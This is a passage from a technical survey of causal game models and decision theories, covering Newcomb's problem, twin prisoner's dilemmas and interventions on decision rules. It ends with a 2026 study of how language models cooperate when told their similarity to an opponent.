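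The two rules therefore form a cycle, which an ordinary causal graph forbids, and a cycle can have several solutions or none. A mechanism node for a decision also can't always be a function of its parents, since an agent may have several equally good rules. Hammond and colleagues use a "rationality relation" instead, which lists every rule the agent might choose in the circumstances. If each agent plays a best response to the other, the hiring game has three kinds of equilibrium:

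| Worker's rule | Firm's rule | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never go to university | Hire everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Go half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hire every graduate and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Always go to university | Hire every graduate and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

### Interventions before and after the choice of policy

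In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents can adapt to it. Suppose the worker and the firm have settled on their decision rules, and someone then sends the worker to university without the firm finding out. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention, because it sets the worker's action after the decision rules are chosen and leaves those rules unchanged.

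University costs the worker 1.5 on average. If the firm's rule is to hire every graduate, the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm never expects to meet a graduate, so its rule may be to hire one with any probability from 0 to 1. The worker's expected payoff from going to university is then between −1.5 and 3.5, and the graph alone doesn't narrow this range.

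A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose, and they know about it. It sets the mechanism node that holds the worker's rule, so it can affect the firm's rule through the arrow between them. If the firm knows that every worker will have a degree, it can't infer a worker's temperament from one. Hiring a random worker is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the firm offers the job and the worker gets 3.5 on average, whichever equilibrium they would otherwise have played.

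Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, it again hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. No equilibrium of the original game contains this rule for the worker, so conditioning on the rule gives no answer. The effect of imposing the rule by intervention can still be calculated, as it can for an act of probability zero.

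The terms "pre-policy" and "post-policy" refer to what the agents know when they choose their rules, not to the order of moves. The worker moves before the firm in both cases.

### An arrow between two decision rules

An arrow from one agent's rule to another's means that changing the first rule could change which rules are best for the second agent. It doesn't mean that the rules are alike. The dependence may be absent in a particular game, because the graphical test only establishes whether it could arise under some set of payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, arrows run both ways between the players' rules, although with the usual payoffs defecting is each player's best reply whatever the other does.

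If one program produces both rules, the natural drawing is different:

Rule 1 ← Program → Rule 2

Hammond and colleagues' definition does not allow for the program node, which matters when someone changes a rule. Suppose player 1 must now always press left, and player 2 knows it. Player 2 will press left if he wants to match and right if he wants to avoid a match. By contrast, changing a shared program so that it outputs "left" makes both players press left, whatever player 2 prefers. Changing only player 1's copy of the program leaves player 2's rule unchanged.

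Rationality relations needn't describe best responses, so a modeller could try to mimic the shared program with a relation that sets player 2's rule equal to player 1's. Setting player 1's rule to "cooperate" before the game would then make both cooperate. But the arrow runs only from player 1 to player 2, as if he were copying her, and an intervention on his rule wouldn't change hers. If player 1 still chooses a best response in the usual way, she holds his rule fixed while comparing her options, so she defects.

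### Interventions that only some agents see

Hammond and colleagues assume that either every agent can adapt to an intervention or none can. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, drop that assumption. They build every intervention from four basic operations:

- Fix a variable in the original graph, by giving it a new probability table and possibly new parents.
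- Fix a mechanism node, for instance by setting an agent's decision rule.
- Add a variable to the original graph.
- Remove a variable from it.

These operations are enough because any altered game can be rebuilt by adding all its variables, removing all the old ones, and then attaching the new relations by which agents choose their rules.

Each agent sees some subset of the interventions. Mishra and colleagues sort the interventions into stages so that each agent believes she is playing the game as it stands at the end of some stage. At each stage, the calculation finds the agents' rules and fixes the rules of those who will see no further changes. The interventions are all post-policy for an agent who sees none of them and all pre-policy for an agent who sees every one.

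A reward can do harm when only some players know about it. In one prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. She now sees two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, while Bob still sees only the one where both defect. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect and Bob defects, they serve an average of 4.5 years between them, compared with 4 without the reward.

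Interventions on the original graph can also remove arrows between mechanism nodes. If the authorities send every worker to university, the worker's rule no longer affects who has a degree, so the firm's best rule no longer depends on the worker's rule. Hiding degrees from the firm removes the same arrow.

Commitment is a pre-policy intervention that an agent performs on her own rule. In another of Mishra and colleagues' examples, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first.

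| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If she instead commits to playing top two-thirds of the time, the highest share at which the follower still plays right, she gets about 3.67.

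The leader gains from committing only if the follower knows about it. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still plays left and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2, which doesn't match their payoffs.) The argument for cooperating with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma is different, because it doesn't require the copy to observe anything. An ordinary opponent in that game would respond to a visible commitment to cooperate by defecting.

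### Agents who disagree about the graph

In Hammond and colleagues' causal games, every agent knows the graph, the probabilities and the payoffs. Vonk and colleagues refine an earlier proposal by Gonzalez Soto and others into a causal Bayesian game, in which agents can disagree about the causal structure. The agents agree on a list of possible graphs, but each has private beliefs about which graph is correct and about what the other agents believe. A strategy specifies what an agent does under each graph. Agents still act independently, with no directed path from one agent's decision to another's.

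In Vonk and colleagues' example, a defender is unsure whether an attacker knows how strongly she could retaliate. She gives equal probability to a graph where he knows and one where he doesn't, while the attacker has no such doubt. In one equilibrium, the attacker holds back under both graphs and the defender doesn't retaliate. In this example, the uncertainty about the graph affects only the payoffs, but Vonk and colleagues warn that more elaborate beliefs could make such games much harder to analyse.

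The shared coin shows why beliefs about beliefs matter. Suppose each player may now stay out of the game and take a certain 0.8, and a player who joins alone gets nothing. Player 2 isn't sure that both of them see the same coin. If he gives probability *s* to a single shared coin and otherwise expects two separate ones, joining a player who follows her coin is worth

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2 = (1 + *s*) / 2

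He should join only if *s* is above 0.6. Player 1 may know for certain that there is just one coin, which means she would get 1 if he joined. But she should join only if she is more than 80% confident that he will, and her confidence depends on what she thinks he believes about the coin. She may therefore stay out even though she has the right graph.

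## Comparing decision theories on graphs with policy nodes (2023 to 2026)

The mechanism nodes of causal games can also represent a predictor. MacDermott and colleagues use them in graphs with a single agent, with an arrow from her decision rule to other people's forecasts of what she will do. They express six decision theories as short calculations on these graphs. The theories differ in whether the agent conditions or intervenes, whether she considers acts or whole rules, and what she thinks an intervention would change.

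### A decision rule in place of a predisposition

In Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues remove the predisposition node and connect the prediction to the agent's decision rule:

Choice ← Rule → Prediction mechanism → Prediction

As before, the money depends on the choice and the prediction. The rule determines the prediction mechanism, so the probability of a one-boxing prediction is 99% if the rule is to take one box and 1% if it is to take both.

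A decision rule has an exact definition in every problem, unlike a predisposition, which is a vague notion that the modeller brings in for one problem. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing about the contents of the opaque box, so her rule is just a choice of act. If both boxes are transparent, the rule specifies an act for a full box and an act for an empty one.

The causal arrow from rule to prediction means that if someone had changed the agent's rule before the predictor examined her, the prediction would have changed too. So she must already have had a rule by then. Spohn faced the same difficulty with his decision node, and the new graph doesn't remove it.

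### Six theories and their verdicts

Let A be the agent's act, O her observations, Π her decision rule and U her utility. Each theory tells her to pick the act *a* or the rule π that maximises one of these quantities:

- EDT: E[U | A = a, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o] in a causal model
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o] in a logical-causal model
- Updateless EDT: E[U | Π = π]
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(Π = π)] in a causal model
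- FDT: E[U | do(Π = π)] in a logical-causal model

An "updateful" agent evaluates acts given what she has observed, while an "updateless" agent evaluates whole rules without conditioning on her observations. In a logical-causal model, an intervention on a rule changes every system that runs the same procedure, not just the agent's own machine. Yudkowsky and Soares have an FDT agent set only her procedure's output for her current observation, but MacDermott and colleagues simplify this by having her set the whole rule.

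| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent intervenes on her choice, which cuts the arrow to it from the rule. An updateless CDT agent intervenes on the rule instead, which leaves both of the rule's outgoing arrows in place. Each rule then has the value that conditioning gives to the corresponding act, so she takes one box without treating her act as evidence or adding a node for an abstract computation.

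Philosophers had already discussed such theories, often under the name policy-CDT. Barnett's earlier Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends one called policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett thinks CDT correctly identifies what depends on a choice but gives the wrong advice about predictors and simulations. Under the proposed theory, the agent ignores some of what she has observed. This is counterintuitive, but Barnett argues that it becomes a virtue when the agent needs to give assurances that others can rely on.

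When the boxes are transparent, the graph gains an arrow from the prediction to the choice, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts. Once she has seen the million, her act tells her nothing more about the prediction, so EDT and CDT agents both take the thousand as well. (One sentence in MacDermott and colleagues' paper has CDT agents taking one box here, but their formula and their table of verdicts both give two.)

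Yet either agent, given the chance before the predictor examined her, would commit to leaving the thousand if she saw the million. Her expected winnings would then match an FDT agent's. An updateless agent acts as she would have committed to act, even if she never had the chance to commit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that to do this she must both evaluate rules instead of acts and stop conditioning on her observations. If she evaluated rules but still conditioned on seeing the full box, the million would be there under every rule, and she would take both boxes.

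In MacAskill's bomb example, an updateless CDT agent too would take the box with the bomb, provided that her rule caused the dead predictor's forecast. The example is therefore an objection to updatelessness, and someone who finds it decisive could still accept logical nodes.

### An updateful form of functional decision theory

MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier version of updateful FDT, though they see some resemblance to Spohn's theory. If the arrow ran from rule to act as usual, do(A = a) would cut it, and the agent would reason like a CDT agent. They therefore suggest reversing the arrow, so that choosing an act logically settles the rule:

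Choice → Rule → Prediction

An agent who uses this graph takes one box in the original problem, but takes both if she can see that the large box is full.

MacDermott and colleagues expect her to disagree with an EDT agent about the letter that demands $100 million and may indicate a scandal, but whether she does depends on the order of the steps in the formula. If she first supposes that she pays and then conditions on the letter's arrival, paying still implies that there is no scandal, so she pays, as an EDT agent would. She refuses only if she updates on the letter first and then holds the probability of a scandal fixed while she compares her options. Stern's examples of the blackened lungs and the underweight baby raised the same question about order.

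In 2021 Scott Garrabrant informally classified decision theories by three distinctions, which give eight combinations. A theory can be evidential or causal, it can be updateful or updateless, and its agent can see herself as controlling either a physical event or the output of an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues reduce the eight to six because they think the last distinction makes no difference to an evidential theorist. Evidence about what she will do here and now is also evidence about what agents like her do in such situations, and vice versa.

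### Two graphs for the twins

Using a causal model requires knowing how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. This is usually clear from the story, but in the twin dilemma an intervention on the agent's rule can mean two different things. Both programs have the same source code, which a compiler translates into a rule that the machine can follow.

On the physical interpretation, the intervention changes the result of that translation on the agent's machine only:

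Choice ← Rule ← Source code → Twin's rule → Twin's choice

On the logical interpretation, it changes how the source code translates everywhere:

Choice ← Rule → Twin's rule → Twin's choice

The arrow between the two rules runs from the deciding agent's rule to her twin's, so the twin would draw it in the opposite direction. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could imagine influence in both directions, but they draw the graph from one agent's perspective.

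An updateless CDT agent uses the physical graph. Her intervention cuts the arrow from the source code to her rule and leaves her twin's rule unchanged, so she defects for the same reason as an ordinary CDT agent. An FDT agent uses the logical graph, where setting her rule also sets her twin's, so she cooperates. Ignoring observations makes no difference here, because neither twin observes anything relevant before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues note that this holds for twins in any game where each player chooses once without observing anything first.

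The updateless CDT agent treats the predictor and the twin differently because her rule causes the prediction but doesn't cause the twin's rule. Her choice therefore depends on how each correlation came about. If someone had made the twin by copying her finished rule, the physical graph would have an arrow from her rule to the twin's, and she would cooperate. If a predictor translated the source code separately, without examining her rule, her rule would not cause the prediction, and she would take both boxes even if this predictor were just as accurate. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which method the predictor uses. Salamon's agent that sets its own circuitry follows the same pattern of choices.

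### Predictions that the agent can see

Some versions of the transparent-box problem don't make sense. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box, and the agent sees the contents before choosing. An agent could decide to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. Any prediction she makes about this agent will be wrong, so she can't be a reliable predictor of its choice.

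The graph shows the trouble as a cycle. The prediction is supposed to depend on the act, and the act depends on the prediction because the agent sees the box:

Prediction → Choice → Prediction

A directed acyclic graph can't contain this loop. MacDermott and colleagues add that the problem also arises for purely statistical claims. For an agent with this rule, it is false that the box is full in 99% of the cases where she takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both.

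The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with the difficulty by banning such rules. Drescher, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, instead had the predictor forecast what the agent would do *if she saw a full box*. That forecast concerns one entry in her decision rule, so it can be correct even if she never sees one. The next table compares the two versions for an infallible predictor.

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Forecasts of her act that would come true | Contents if the forecast is about a full box | Winnings |
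|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Either | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Neither | Empty | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Two-boxing | Empty | $1,000 |

The agent's rule may allow one correct forecast, two or none when the forecast is about her act, but every rule leads to exactly one outcome when the forecast is about her response to a full box. MacDermott and colleagues generalize this to the principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's rule and never directly on her act. The arrows then run from rule to prediction, from prediction to choice and from rule to choice, so the graph has no loop.

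### How an agent could learn each model

The formulas assume that the agent already has the probabilities she needs. MacDermott and colleagues describe how she could obtain them for each theory. An EDT agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they observe, do and get. A CDT agent needs a randomised trial that assigns acts to similar agents at random. The experimenter must be outside the system so that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of acts.

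Suppose half of a population would take one box, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group. Three studies of the same people would find the following average winnings.

| Study | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Watch what people choose | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assign acts after the predictor has filled the box | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Assign rules before the predictor examines people | $990,000 | $11,000 |

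The figures in the last row assume that the predictor detects an assigned rule as easily as an ordinary one. A researcher could test this assumption by experiment, and so test the arrow from rule to prediction.

FDT has no corresponding study. People can imagine a world in which every copy of a program translated differently, but MacDermott and colleagues say that the idea isn't yet precise enough for anyone to measure its effects, even in principle. If two exact copies run from one file, an engineer could edit the file and watch both machines. In this case, the physical intervention on the source code has the same effect as the logical one. Editing the file wouldn't help with a rival who has only a rough model of the agent.

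MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observations of agents whose rules are known, and they think it differs from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

### Judging a theory by imposing it on a population

A table of verdicts records what agents do, but not which of them choose well. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes a measure and applies it to Newcomb's problem.

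His graphs have one node for an agent's decision theory and another for her subjective model, meaning her beliefs about probabilities and causal effects. He compares the theory node to MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule, but notes that they didn't formally separate what the agent believes from what is true. He judges theories from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get everyone in a population to follow one theory, for instance through education. He counts a theory as best if imposing it would give people the highest average utility.

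Sjölander first assumes that agents correctly estimate the quantities their theory uses, and that a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and that no theory does better than one he calls personal decision theory. Followers of that theory choose the act that would be best for them individually, whereas his CDT agents choose the act with the best average result for the population. If smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for the other 40%, all CDT agents smoke and only 60% of them get their better result, while all followers of personal decision theory get theirs. Much of this advantage comes from his definition of CDT, which leaves out the agent's own observations. A CDT agent who could observe which group she belonged to would also choose correctly.

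In Newcomb's problem a theory can also matter in another way, because the predictor may detect which one a person follows:

Act ← Theory → Prediction

The predictor may also use other traits, such as age and education, which can influence the theory, the agent's beliefs, the act and the prediction.

Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. Let *c* be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone has to follow CDT, and let *e* be the same probability for EDT. CDT agents take both boxes. EDT agents take one, provided that the predictor has a good enough record, which Sjölander assumes. The average payoffs are

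CDT: *x* + *z*(1 − *c*)

EDT: *z*(1 − *e*)

The difference between them is *x* − *z*(*c* − *e*). Sjölander writes Δ for *c* − *e*, which is the causal effect of the theory on the prediction. So CDT does better when

Δ < *x*/*z*

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001.

| Δ | CDT's average payoff minus EDT's |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| 0.98 | −$979,000 |

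The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine Δ. Suppose she predicts only from people's education, which strongly influences the theory they follow. Her record may be excellent, but if a policy changed everyone's theory and not their schooling, her forecasts would stay the same and people following CDT would get $1,000 more than those following EDT. If she instead reads signs of the theory in people's eye movements or brain activity, her forecasts would change with the policy, and even a small change would favour EDT.

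The result also depends on Sjölander's assumption that the predictor makes the same forecasts under any two theories that lead everyone to the same act. EDT therefore ties with every other theory whose followers always take one box, so conditioning itself does not explain its win. A theory that tells people to randomise may do slightly better than either EDT or CDT. For example, if people take both boxes with probability *p* and the predictor then expects two-boxing with probability *p*², the best value of *p* is 0.0005, which yields 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

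A two-boxer can accept these calculations, because the imposed theory is in place before the prediction. The question of what a policy-maker should teach is then about dispositions, and many two-boxers already separate that from how to act once the boxes are filled.

Sjölander treats agents as acting independently and leaves their interactions for later work. His measure would be harder to interpret if some agents were copies of the same program, such as two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other. If a policy-maker imposes a decision theory on everyone, both copies receive it, so they do better under a theory that leads to cooperation. If she imposes it on only one copy and the other's behaviour stays the same, the first copy does better under a theory that leads to defection. The measure would need a rule for who counts as part of the population.

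### Statistics about people and simulations of a person

How much a decision theory affects the forecast depends on how the predictor works. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) argues that one should take both boxes if the prediction rests on statistics about categories of people, and one box if it rests on a simulation of one's own thoughts. He argues that CDT leads to the right choice in both cases.

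Neal wants a version of Newcomb's problem that someone could stage with present technology. A predictor might sort people by education and blood pressure, record how often each group takes one box, and forecast accordingly. EDT and CDT conflict even if the predictor does only slightly better than chance, and Neal thinks ordinary differences between groups would easily allow that. It is harder to ensure that nothing a participant knows about herself changes how far she trusts the forecast. If a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only about her subject, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so even an EDT agent would take both boxes.

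In one of his examples, Norwegians and Italians have settled a town. They differ in religion, reading and much else, and a predictor uses some of these differences to forecast their choices with 80% accuracy. A participant doesn't know which differences matter. A simple graph of her situation is:

Choice ← Rule ← Background → Prediction

If she conditions on her act, the expected value is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. Neal argues that if she knew exactly how her background affected both her choice and the forecast, she would do better to take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible causal story, she should take both even without knowing which story is correct.

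He supports this with an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. She fills the opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first they find the two equally likely. A participant who takes one box and considers herself typical should now believe with probability

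(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

that one-boxers are the majority, so an EDT agent takes one box. But the opaque box is either full for everyone or empty for everyone, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. The argument that one-boxers end up richer fails here.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects the step from known causes to unknown ones. He argues that learning the causes changes the problem, because the agent's act then no longer indicates what is in the box. It is therefore consistent to take one box before learning the causes and both boxes afterwards. This position is coherent, but it is still odd that an EDT agent would pay not to know what is in the box.

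The verdicts in the town case also differ from those in MacDermott and colleagues' table. No arrow runs from the participant's rule to the prediction, so an updateless CDT agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent does too, unless she thinks the townspeople behind the statistics use a decision procedure similar to hers. An updateless EDT agent takes one box, because her rule is evidence about her background. If Neal is right that people could set up such a problem, updateless EDT is a poorer substitute for FDT than MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

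Neal thinks that a predictor could reach an accuracy such as 99.99% only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so that someone facing the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, leaving the thousand costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, choosing one box puts $1,000,000 in the box for the real participant. With equal probabilities, the expected gain from one-boxing is

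0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A CDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so whenever her probability of being the simulation was above about 0.001. She needs no node for a rule or a computation, because she considers only what her own act would cause. But she must care about the real participant's winnings. A CDT agent who cared only about herself would take both boxes, because she would have nothing at stake if she were the simulation.

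If Neal is right, the strong appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is not evidence for EDT over CDT, because both theories recommend it. His criterion fits less well when a predictor reads a person's settled rule from a brain scan without simulating any thoughts. An updateless CDT agent takes one box there, but Neal's argument for one-boxing doesn't apply, because the predictor runs no conscious simulation that the agent might be.

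Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations of the participant and predicts the choice that most of them make. If the participant and her simulations can each randomise, each should take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. He concludes that one shouldn't treat them as a single person who must make a single choice. But choosing one randomising rule for all four gives the same probability, since each can follow the rule with a separate random draw. The example counts against a graph that forces their acts to match, but not against one in which a shared rule influences separate acts.

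### Players who are similar but not identical

Neal compares an ordinary prisoner's dilemma to the impersonal problem, because the other player's choice is as good a guide to any similar person's choice as to their partner's. In his version, a player who cooperates gives the other player $1,000,000, and a player who defects gains $1,000. If people from one population form random pairs, cooperators end up $1,000 worse off on average than defectors. If pairs form within groups, and some groups contain more cooperators than others, cooperators may do better on average. Neal still recommends defecting, because players can't choose their group. He sets aside artificial intelligences, which someone could copy exactly, as a different problem that may have a different right answer, so his advice to defect doesn't extend to two copies of a program.

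In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to being told how similar they are to the other player in a game. They tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma, using similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and ten samples per decision, and tested a smaller set of models in four other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80% but in none at 100%. In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that both players would act alike. Yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated in response to scores said to come from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls.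 The main test shows how models respond to a stated score rather than how they handle correlated choice, because the scores were not based on any measurement of the players. The researchers later calculated scores from the models' answers to test questions and had the models play one another, but each player still saw only a number. A test of correlated choice would need to vary how closely the two players' decisions actually match and check whether their choices change as a result.
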